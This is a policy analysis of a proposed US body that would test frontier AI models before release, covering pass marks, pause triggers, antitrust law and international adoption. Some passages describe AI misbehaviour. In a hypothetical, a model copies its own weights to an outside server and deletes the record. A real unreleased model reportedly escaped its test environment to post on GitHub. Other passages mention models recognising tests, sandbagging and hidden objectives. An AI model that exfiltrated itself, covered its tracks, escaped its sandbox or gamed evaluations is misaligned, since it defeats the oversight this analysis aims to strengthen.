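The Standards Body might hold secret tests, a list of unfixed flaws and unreleased models that lack safeguards. Hassabis asks laboratories to maintain strong cybersecurity but sets no such standard for the body itself. The executive order is better on this point because it requires government access to include protections against hacking, insider threats and theft of intellectual property.

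The simplest way for the Standards Body to limit the damage from theft is to hold less material. Testers could work inside a laboratory's own secure facility or a National Lab, and delete any copy of a model when the review ends. Separate teams could handle separate companies, so that one corrupt employee couldn't take everything. These measures would cost more and make it harder for testers to compare models, but a theft from the Standards Body could do more damage than many of the releases it reviews.

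Deciding how much of the findings to keep secret is harder. Publishing a detailed account of how a model helped to design a weapon would be dangerous. But if everything is classified, the public can't tell a careful examiner from a lenient one, and Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn that the body could turn into an offshoot of the intelligence agencies. Something similar may already be happening without a Standards Body. On 6 December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compared the NSA's efforts over AI and encryption to "a secret regulatory regime".

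The Standards Body could publish the scores, the margins of error and the number of days it had for testing, while keeping dangerous methods and unfixed flaws secret. The Kimi K3 assessment is a precedent, because its chart compared how often models succeeded in writing exploits without showing how to write one.

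## From voluntary review to legal requirement, and the power to slow development

The strongest powers the Standards Body could gain are compulsory review and a coordinated slowdown, and Hassabis gives each about a sentence in his essay. Review would become compulsory once the testing protocol proved "effective and robust", but he doesn't say who would decide that, on what evidence or by when.

### The case for starting with volunteers

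A voluntary review can begin as soon as the laboratories sign contracts, while a compulsory one must wait for Congress. Political support for a voluntary review is also easier to win. The Trump administration has publicly resisted anything like "an FDA for AI", according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*. Kahn thinks a scheme that starts voluntarily and costs taxpayers nothing may be the most likely to win the President's approval. Even David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who generally opposes licensing, saw merit in the idea.

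A better argument is that the tests aren't ready. A law that enforced a bad test could block harmless models from the market and approve dangerous ones. In a trial period, testers can make mistakes like those in the 2026 cyber exercises before anyone's right to sell a product depends on the results.

Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer and scientific director of the research non-profit LawZero, understands the pragmatic case, but Kahn quotes him as saying "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" from voluntary to mandatory rules. Bengio also wants independent audits of whether companies meet the standards.

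FINRA's history supports him, because membership of its predecessor stayed voluntary for 44 years. The SEC still regulated brokers who stayed out, so the delay did limited harm. A laboratory that stayed out of the Standards Body would have no equivalent regulator. The Frontier Labs would also help write the first tests, and any that preferred the voluntary stage could prolong that stage by continuing to find faults in the tests.

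### Deciding that the tests work

The government overseer should decide whether the tests work and publish its reasons, because the Standards Body has an interest in declaring its own tests a success and a laboratory that fears failing them has an interest in disputing that. The overseer would need criteria fixed in advance. Hassabis offers none, so the ones below are illustrative and don't come from any published plan.

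| Question | Illustrative criterion |
|---|---|
| Do testers catch dangerous models? | They flag all 29 models in which another team has secretly planted a dangerous ability or behaviour |
| Do harmless models pass? | No more than 1 harmless model in 20 fails |
| Would other testers agree? | Two teams working separately reach the same verdict on at least 18 of 20 models |
| Is the review quick enough? | Testers finish 9 reviews in 10 within 30 days |
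| Is testing safe? | Six months pass without a model reaching an outside system or a thief obtaining test material |

The first criterion matters most. If testers caught 29 planted models out of 29, the overseer could be 95% confident that they catch more than 90% of such models. If they caught 10 out of 10, the true rate could be as low as 74% at the same confidence level. Real releases can't provide this evidence, because there are too few of them and nobody knows for certain which ones are dangerous.

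Anthropic tried something similar on a small scale in 2025. It trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover what it was. Three succeeded, and the one that failed had no access to the model's parameters or training data. A poor score would show that the tests don't work, but even a perfect one would not prove that they do, because planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

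Congress could provide Bengio's roadmap by passing the law at the start. The compulsory stage would begin a year after the first review unless the overseer published a finding that the tests had failed to meet the criteria. Since 1892, the Supreme Court has accepted laws that depend on an official's finding. The overseer would then have to justify a delay, whereas under Hassabis's wording the compulsory stage is delayed if nobody acts. A year is short, but by Hassabis's own forecast, open models could have the most dangerous capabilities by about January 2028.

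### Pass marks, appeals and penalties

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". These tools include a duty to fix what testers find and a clear division of responsibilities. The compulsory stage of Hassabis's proposal would supply the main tool, exclusion from the US market, but a laboratory would need to know what leads to that penalty and how to contest it.

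Whoever sets the pass mark has to decide whether developers must prove a model safe or testers must prove it dangerous. If a model is allowed to take some forbidden action in at most 1% of runs, testers need 299 runs without seeing that action to be 95% confident that the model meets the limit. After 100 such runs, they can rule out only rates above about 3%. A hurried review therefore favours the developer if testers have to prove danger, but no model would pass one if the developer had to prove safety. For the gravest dangers, the developer should have to prove safety, which would also give it a reason to submit the model early.

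Appeals would have to be far quicker than FINRA's, and aviation law is a better guide. In an emergency, the FAA can revoke an operator's certificate immediately, and the operator can ask the National Transportation Safety Board to review whether the emergency is real. The Board must answer that question within five days and decide the whole appeal within 60. Appeals over AI models could follow the same timetable, with a new team rerunning the disputed test while the model stays off the market.

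Fines on FINRA's scale, about 0.01% of revenue, would be too small to deter laboratories. A laboratory with $60 billion in annual revenue would pay $6 million, less than it earns in an hour. A laboratory that releases a model without passing review should have to withdraw it and give up any revenue from it. The penalty should be heavier for hiding results or training a model to do badly on capability tests. A laboratory that fails honestly should face no penalty beyond the delay, since it would otherwise have a reason to conceal problems.

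The government also needs a way to act when a danger appears after release, through a more formal process than it used in June. A named official could sign each order and show the developer the evidence, and the order would lapse after 14 days unless the official renewed it and gave reasons. The June controls lasted 18 days, so under this rule the government would have had to justify them at least once. Open weights can't be recalled once they are published, so the government would have to be able to act before publication.

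### From an alarming result to a pause

Hassabis writes that the framework could be "ratcheted up" to include a slowdown "if deemed necessary". He does not say who would decide this, what would trigger a slowdown, how long it would last or how anyone would check that the laboratories had complied.

In June, Anthropic had said that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates" (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Felstead also describes the most developed scheme so far, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. In their scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the other developers, who pause work on similar models. They resume once somebody has investigated the danger and reduced it below a set threshold.

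Some critics doubt that the Standards Body could slow development. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary that collects reactions to the essay, quotes two of them. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complains that Hassabis has no plan for what to do once models prove dangerous, and Aaron Scher does not think the body could enact, verify and enforce a slowdown. They are partly right, as a hypothetical case shows.

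Imagine five Frontier Labs, A to E. On 1 March, testers give A's newest model a series of long research tasks. In 3 of 40 runs it copies its own parameters to an outside server and deletes the record. That result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 2% to about 20%, and A argues that the model took the exercise for a game. **Missing decision: what result is bad enough to trigger a pause.**

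The testers think this one is. They could take it to the Standards Body's board, but its industry directors work for A or for A's competitors. They could take it to the government overseer, who answers to the President. **Missing decision: who may call a pause.**

Suppose the board calls one on 8 March. A could cancel the release, stop training the model or stop its own engineers from using it, and these are very different sacrifices. B is six weeks behind with a model built in much the same way, while D's models are far weaker. A Chinese developer may also have a Frontier-class model, but the Standards Body has no hold over it except access to American customers. **Missing decision: which work stops, and at which companies.**

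B, C and D agree to stop for 90 days, and E refuses. Hassabis's word is "coordinating", which could mean anything from chairing a meeting to issuing an order. One refusal might be enough to end the pause. On Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year, 90 days of progress is worth about 3.5 points on its capabilities index, more than twice the gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models in the summer of 2026. **Missing decision: whether a laboratory may say no.**

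If E gives in, the others will want proof that it has stopped. Its data centres will still be running, because customers are still using its older models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts huge numbers of tasks, and from outside the computers producing those attempts look much like computers serving customers. Inspectors would need records of what each cluster was doing, and probably access to staff. **Missing decision: what inspectors may see.**

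In May, A presents a retrained model that behaves well in 40 new runs. If the old rate was 7.5% and nothing had changed, there would be only about a 4% chance of this, so the fix has probably helped. But 40 clean runs can't rule out a rate of up to 7%, and the model may have learned to recognise the test. **Missing decision: what evidence ends the pause, and who accepts it.**

The order in which laboratories resume also matters. If the others restart while A waits, A is penalized for reporting honestly, and the next laboratory will be tempted not to look for problems. If everyone has to wait for A, one company's failure can hold up the whole industry. A fixed end date, which the overseer could extend only by publishing its reasons, would probably make laboratories more willing to join.

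### What a release review cannot see

A slowdown restricts training, but testers who receive a finished model just before release learn very little about how its developer is training the next one. A laboratory could break its promise to slow down and use the new model internally for months before submitting it for testing.

The July attack on Hugging Face shows the same gap. One of the two OpenAI models involved was an "internal-only research prototype" that the company never intended to release, according to its statement in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), so a review before release would not have covered it. Kahn describes an unreleased OpenAI model that spent an hour looking for holes in its closed test environment, then used them to post its results on the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI itself decided to pause the model's deployment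 and build new safeguards.

Dario Amodei wants every frontier company to admit outside evaluators, as Anthropic has promised to do, and to let them examine training as well as finished models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls this the key step in verifying any commitment on the pace of development and compares the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic's plan gives evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish findings, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

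Embedded evaluators would do more to verify a slowdown than anything in Hassabis's essay, and his design doesn't rule them out. But they would see only what happens at companies that admit them, and they would need a full list of each company's computing clusters, since a company could train models on a cluster they didn't know about.

### What the laboratories' leaders said in autumn 2026

Over the summer, the leaders of the main laboratories explained why none of them could slow down alone. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including Amodei, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for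 safety slowdown* (2026).

By September several of them wanted to start slowing development. Cawley (2026) reported on 11 September, in *'No one is prepared for the consequences'*, that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said development needed to slow. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing in his essay, which appeared at about the same time: AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable version of the Hugging Face swarm could take over the entire internet. He argued that an extra year or two of work on safety could greatly reduce the risk. He added that pacing did not mean halting training.

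Altman agreed the next day and said OpenAI would give evaluators the same access. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Hassabis said the details needed refining but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

On 23 September, Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI had "unilaterally slowed down in the past" and would do it again (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). He also said that companies shouldn't train a model unless they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control. That would put the decision before training, much earlier than Hassabis's review, though Altman did not say who would judge the case.

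Some evidence supports his claim about the past, since he has said that the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause its own training. But a company's pause after its own accident does not show that it would hold back while a rival overtook it.

At the same meeting Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). This is a serious difficulty for Hassabis because his Standards Body would answer to the US government, which could refuse to approve a slowdown even if all the laboratories wanted one.

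Their motives also deserve some suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing the race down. Amodei may still be right about the danger, but his company's position is a good reason for somebody other than the leading companies to set the pace.

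### The antitrust problem

Antitrust law is meant to prevent competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they treat an agreement that does nothing but limit output as illegal per se, without considering the reasons for it. Felstead thinks courts could treat a formal pact to pause this way.

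Even a court that weighed the reasons might reject safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Private plaintiffs can claim triple damages, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government decides not to.

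Binding promises, notices to rivals, inspections and penalties would make a pause effective, but they are also the best evidence against the companies involved because they help prove that there was an agreement. A company that slows down by itself, as Altman described, runs little legal risk. The Standards Body would fall somewhere between these two cases. Felstead considers having each laboratory sign a separate contract with a common auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. He finds this easier to defend than a direct pact, but one company's failed test would still restrict another company's output.

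The September statements soon led four consumers to sue Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Their complaint is based on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's view that coordination would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one. Executives' praise for a rival's essay is weak evidence of a conspiracy, but even a weak case is expensive to defend, and fear of being sued may already have limited safety work. Lawfare noted that when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only released ones, possibly for this reason.

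Government supervision can protect an industry body from antitrust claims, and two Supreme Court cases about the securities industry show how much supervision is needed. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had made its members cut their direct telephone lines to an outside broker without giving him a hearing. The Court let his antitrust claim go ahead, partly because the SEC had no power to review such decisions. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court protected the exchange's fixed commissions because the SEC had power over them and had used it. By analogy, a slowdown that a federal overseer had approved under a statute would be much safer from antitrust claims than one that the Standards Body arranged and the overseer merely tolerated.

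A law that required developers to stop at specified thresholds would reduce the antitrust risk further, because obeying a legal duty is not a conspiracy. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. An antitrust exemption would be a smaller step for Congress, since it would allow the laboratories to agree without requiring them to. Amodei wants a narrow exemption that covers safety discussions. The companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad one, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

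Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, has questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety rules and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". They have reason to be wary, because a pause could protect the leading companies from competitors, and executives who meet to discuss safety can also discuss prices. An exemption should therefore cover only listed safety measures, expire on a fixed date and require a government official to attend the meetings.

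Laboratories may be able to do some joint safety work without a new law. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing routes leave more room for this work than the debate over a waiver suggests. One possibility is the Defense Production Act, which gives companies an antitrust defence for voluntary agreements that the government sponsors and approves for national defence. That approval would have to come from an administration that has rejected a pause. The Justice Department and the FTC also opened an inquiry in February 2026 into new guidance on collaboration between competitors, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). Guidance would help laboratories share test results, but it would not bind the courts or stop private lawsuits.

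None of these American measures would protect the companies in Europe, where they sell the same models. Constantin reports that the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions from its competition rules in 2004, and that the only soft safe harbour it has since written for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability.

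## How a US body would become an international one

Even a slowdown authorised by Congress would bind only companies within reach of American law, and some of the strongest open-weight models come from China. Hassabis therefore needs his framework to spread to other countries, which he covers in two sentences. The United States would act first, its framework would become "a strong starting point for creating shared international standards", and other countries would ideally then agree on how to manage the most serious risks. He doesn't say whether their governments would join the Standards Body, copy it or accept its results.

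Other governments probably couldn't share control of the body. For the constitutional reasons above, a private body with compulsory powers in the US needs an American agency with final authority over its decisions, so the EU or Japan could not hold a veto. Foreign experts could sit on the board and foreign governments could use the test results, but a regulator that several countries controlled jointly would have to be a second organisation.

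### Access to the American market

Once models had to pass the body's tests before being deployed in the US, any foreign company that wanted American customers would have to take them. Other governments might then rely on the results instead of running their own tests. Kahn compares this with medicine, where regulators in many countries rely heavily on the decisions of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). He thinks the new body could in practice set the world's standards if its tests were strict enough.

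The FDA gets nearly half its budget from industry fees, so industry money alone doesn't stop foreign regulators from relying on a US body. But the FDA is a government agency, and a drug company can give the same trial data to every regulator, so each can check the FDA's reasoning. Regulators couldn't make the same check if a test were secret or its result classified.

Countries can also quickly stop relying on another country's regulator. Most aviation authorities had accepted the American certification of Boeing's 737 MAX. After the aircraft's second crash, on 10 March 2019, China grounded it on 11 March and the EU on 12 March, both before the US did. The European regulator then carried out its own review before letting the aircraft fly again. One disaster involving a model that had passed its tests could similarly damage the Standards Body's reputation.

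Market access gives the US no leverage over a developer that doesn't want American customers. Kahn gives the example of a model that a government builds for its own military, which could still endanger people everywhere. A company could also sell only in China, or publish a model's weights on a foreign website where Americans could download them. Congress could ban American cloud services from hosting a model that had not passed, but people could still run private copies.

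Hassabis also doesn't say whether American military models would need to pass the body's tests. A model built only for the Pentagon arguably never enters "the US market". If the United States exempted such models, other governments would have an excuse to exempt theirs. The EU's AI Act already excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

### How the IAEA differs

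| | Standards Body | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Founding treaty | None; the US would establish it | A statute in force since 1957; most inspection duties come from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 |
| Members | Hassabis mentions no member states; Frontier Labs would submit models | About 180 states |
| Funding | Mostly from industry | Member states, with richer ones paying more |
| Inspections | Tests of models that laboratories hand over; Hassabis mentions no site visits | Visits to nuclear sites, with samples, cameras and seals |
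| What it measures | What a model can do | How much nuclear material a country has, and where |
| Who enforces | The US, by keeping models that fail off its market | A board of 35 states can report violations to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions |

An AI agency that followed this pattern might not cover military models. The five nuclear-armed states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises accept inspections only at sites they volunteer, and the inspections do not cover their weapons.

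The IAEA's history offers some support for starting with one country. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in 1953, and it opened four years later with the Soviet Union as a member. But most countries had no duty to open all their nuclear sites to inspection until the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Hassabis expects AGI within a few years, so a 17-year wait for compulsory inspections would be too long.

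### Why plutonium is easier to track than a model

Much of an IAEA inspector's work is bookkeeping. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 100 and ships out 80. It should have 520 left. If inspectors find only 512, then 8 kilograms are missing, which is about what the IAEA assumes a country needs for a first bomb.

Real plants are harder to audit, though a kilogram of plutonium can still be in only one place at a time. At a plant that processes 8 tonnes a year, a 1% measurement error is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, so inspectors also need cameras and seals.

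A thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so a stocktake would show nothing missing. At four bits per parameter, the 2.8 trillion parameters of Moonshot's Kimi K3 take up about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Instruments can also identify plutonium by its radiation, but nobody can tell how dangerous a model is without running it, and even a month of tests may miss something.

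Training runs are nearly as hard to track. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) contrasts enrichment plants, which inspectors can physically examine, with data centres, where outsiders see little. Even inspectors inside a data centre would have trouble telling training from customer use, just as they would during a slowdown.

The chips are the closest equivalent to nuclear material. They are physical objects, few companies can make the best ones, and inspectors could count them. They are also concentrated in a few places. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's finding that the US has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. An agreement between those two countries alone would cover most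 of that computing power.

The IAEA has used its 8-kilogram figure for decades, but the dangerous number of chips keeps falling because better methods reduce the computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. If that requirement halved every year, a limit of 10,000 chips would have to fall to 1,250 after three years to offer the same protection. Inspectors would also have to find undeclared data centres. The IAEA learned how hard this is after the 1991 Gulf War, when it discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared sites.

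### Hassabis's earlier proposals

For years, Hassabis's preferred model was CERN, the laboratory near Geneva where governments jointly fund particle physics research. In the Stanford conversation that McDowell published, he said that if he could have waved a magic wand, he would have built AGI in a research facility like that. The best scientists would have criticised each other's ideas and tried to understand each step before taking the next. AGI might have taken ten years longer, he said, but specialised systems such as AlphaFold, his company's program for predicting protein shapes, would have brought benefits in the meantime.

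A laboratory of this kind would have prevented much of the race among companies, while the Standards Body would only supervise it. At times Hassabis also suggested pairing the laboratory with an inspection body like the IAEA, which is probably why some accounts connect the IAEA with his 2026 plan.

At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Hassabis insisted that any rules be international, because otherwise "you'll get nations competing". The US and the UK had just refused to sign a statement on AI safety there. He had no specific recipe for achieving international rules, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025). That April he told Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, that the world needed standards for how developers build AI systems, what goals they give them and how people use them. By June he was calling greater cooperation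 "difficult" in "today's geopolitical context", according to AFP's *International agreement on AI 'hard to achieve', says Google's AI chief* (2025).

At Davos in January 2026, a Bloomberg journalist asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other big AI company agreed to one. "I think so," he replied, adding that he had always dreamed of scientific collaboration as AGI came close (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). In a separate session, transcribed by the World Economic Forum, he called for international "minimum safety standards for deployment" and a slightly slower pace. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, said a CERN-like organisation was "a million years from where we are".

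By July Hassabis had reversed the order, putting American rules first and international agreement later. He had given part of the reason at Stanford, where he said that AI had learned language from the internet far better than he expected. That made it a product companies could improve with money and engineering, and a fierce commercial race followed. After that, rival companies were unlikely to merge their work into one laboratory, but they might let one body test their AI. The June interventions had also shown that the US government was willing to act.

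His 2025 objection still applies to his own plan, though. If only one country makes its companies wait, other countries have a reason to compete by not waiting.

### Altman's forum and the June G7 meeting

Sam Altman wanted governments to be involved from the start. In February 2026 he said the world might need "something like an IAEA" that could respond quickly to changes in AI, according to Outlook India's *Altman Calls For Global AI Regulator* (2026). On 17 June he took a version of this idea to the G7 summit in Évian, France, where the leaders of seven large democracies had lunch with AI executives, including Hassabis. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reported that the group discussed an international forum, potentially led by the US, to set standards for advanced models.

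Altman gave more detail in the Financial Times on 1 July. According to SiliconANGLE, he proposed a forum that would set standards and assess what AI models can do and how dangerous they are. Its members would include government representatives and independent experts. Countries and companies that followed its rules would get access to the technology. Altman cited aviation safety rules and international financial standards as precedents alongside the IAEA, so calling his plan an "IAEA for AI" is a simplification.

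According to Axios, Altman's forum would use access to frontier models, as well as to markets, as leverage. This would give it a way to pressure countries with no AI companies of their own, which Hassabis's plan lacks. It would work badly against China, which has its own models and gives many of them away. A country that lost access to GPT could download a Chinese model such as Kimi instead, and the threat of being cut off might persuade it to switch early.

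Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he used to chair. The G20 set up that board in 2009, after the financial crisis. It has no founding treaty, and its decisions aren't legally binding. Members agree on standards, put them into their national rules and review one another's progress.

This is probably a better guide than the IAEA to how Hassabis's plan could spread. The Standards Body could represent the US alongside Britain's AISI, the European Commission and testers from other countries. The members could agree on a common method and repeat a sample of one another's tests. Governments could set this up much faster than they could negotiate a treaty, but a member that ignored the standards would face little more than embarrassment.

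The G7 did less than these discussions suggested. In their *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), the leaders asked finance ministers and central bankers to keep discussing AI's risks and opportunities, and a group of cyber experts to share more information. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, reports that they also agreed on "impartial evaluations" and common standards for assessing models. They did not set up a body to carry out the evaluations. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended that the G7 accept the companies' offer, provided that governments and civil society help write the standards and the results are enforceable.

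### Why allies might refuse

Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy expect officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to let an American, industry-funded body judge international standards. The June order against Anthropic gave those officials a practical reason for reluctance by cutting off foreigners without warning. Days later, G7 leaders met and discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Bitter says the shutdown intensified those countries' worries about depending on the US, and that several are already spending heavily to become more independent.

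An ally might accept the Standards Body's test results and still object to the American government deciding how to act on them. If a French model failed, a US official could keep it off the American market even if France considered it safe. The US could also withhold an American model from France on the grounds that tests had found it dangerous. A promise to share results with allied testers, and to notify them before restricting access, would address some of these objections. Hassabis briefed European officials before he published, but he mentions no such promise.

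The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to test models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers don't need the Commission's approval before release, so the Standards Body's compulsory stage would be stricter than European law on that point. A laboratory could probably use the same test results for the Standards Body and the Commission, but only if the Standards Body let the Commission see enough to judge them.

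The overlap with AISI is more direct, since AISI already tests unreleased American models. If the Standards Body, AISI and a European tester each took 30 days, testing one after another would delay a model by three months, compared with one month if they all tested at the same time. After the White House's brief attempt in September to put American testers first, allies would want a written agreement to test in parallel.

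### China's programme and its talks with the US

ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* asks why China would heed an American standards body. Sales in the US are one possible reason, but a Chinese developer would have to hand its unreleased model to testers who work with US national security agencies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the US would investigate whether Chinese companies were stealing American AI technology, Kahn reported. Moonshot might fear that submitting its next model would give the investigators evidence. The risk is smaller for a developer that is about to publish its weights, since the testers would see them only a few weeks early.

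China is meanwhile building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and its headquarters are tentatively planned for Shanghai. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed the founding agreement at a conference there that opened three days after Hassabis published his essay. At the conference, President Xi Jinping argued against a single country dominating AI and offered developing countries Chinese technology and training.

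No Western country and few African ones signed. Experts at a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought the organisation was more about appearances than clear commitments, and that China had helped other countries more by releasing open models. Those models give China an advantage, because a government that can run one on its own computers may see little reason to accept American tests in return for access.

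A Chinese research academy has also invited organisations around the world to pool their methods for evaluating models. This could lead to two testing systems with different pass marks, and a developer could choose the one that suited it unless its customers insisted on both.

After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the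 talks.

The incident channel may be the most useful result so far. The Standards Body could use it to warn China about a dangerous ability without handing over the model or the test. Military models are also a subject for talks between governments, because conditions on market access can't cover them.

### Calls for a global institution

Many governments want something broader than an American body or talks between two powers. All 193 UN member states could take part in the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026. The US sent a White House adviser, who spoke mainly about adopting AI and economic growth. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Hassabis says that everyone should have access to AI's benefits, but his design includes no way to provide that access,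 which could make poorer countries reluctant to support it.

On 22 September the Dutch government published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint statement from leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission. It calls for mandatory testing before release by evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had called for pacing frontier models a week earlier, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026).

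This has much in common with Hassabis's compulsory stage, but governments would set the international standards. The call's signatories included Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed on the day of publication (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). US and Chinese companies build nearly all the leading models. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement when the UK takes over the G20 presidency.

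In November a smaller group of governments and companies endorsed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). They agreed that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but Google did not, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. This is awkward for Hassabis because it makes his employer look less willing than its competitors to join an international effort.

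On 23 November António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for AI risks backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. The UN's next Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, falls about halfway through that year and is the last one that member states have authorised. Even if countries meet the deadline, they will have a framework only about two months before January 2028, when Hassabis thinks open models could have the most dangerous capabilities.

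## Attempts to set the body up: executive order, company agreement and statute

Between July and December 2026, people in the United States tried to create the Standards Body through an executive order, a contract among companies and an act of Congress. These attempts have so far produced a stalled order, a plan among three companies, a set of voluntary pledges and three competing bills.

### The Treasury plan and the stalled order

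An executive order is the fastest route, but it can only direct federal agencies to use powers and money they already have. It could direct CAISI to share classified tests with a private body, or perhaps direct agencies to favour AI suppliers whose models had passed. It could not make a company join or pay a levy. The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 bars an agency from setting up a corporation to act for it unless a statute specifically authorises this, so the companies would have to incorporate the body themselves. A later president could also cancel the order, as Trump did with Biden's.

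Hassabis had briefed the administration for months before he published his proposal and planned to lobby policymakers in Washington the week after. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reported praise for the plan from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and from Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who often disagree. Altman called it "thoughtful". Mustafa Suleyman, also of Microsoft, endorsed it.

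The endorsements were easy to give, since the essay bound nobody to anything, and they probably applied more to the voluntary stage than to the compulsory one. David Sacks is the clearest case. He saw merit in the idea, but within days of the essay he blamed the success of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on America "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of AI models. The compulsory stage of Hassabis's plan would be a form of approval.

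By then the administration had a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. It called for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC, as FINRA does. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it, and Trump had not yet seen it. Officials wanted to answer the laboratories' complaints about the June interventions and to reassure Wall Street firms worried about AI-driven cyberattacks. The plan would have given both industries a larger part in setting safety standards. Hassabis mentions no role for banks. They might have been a useful counterweight to the laboratories, because a bank that fears being hacked has little reason to want lenient tests.

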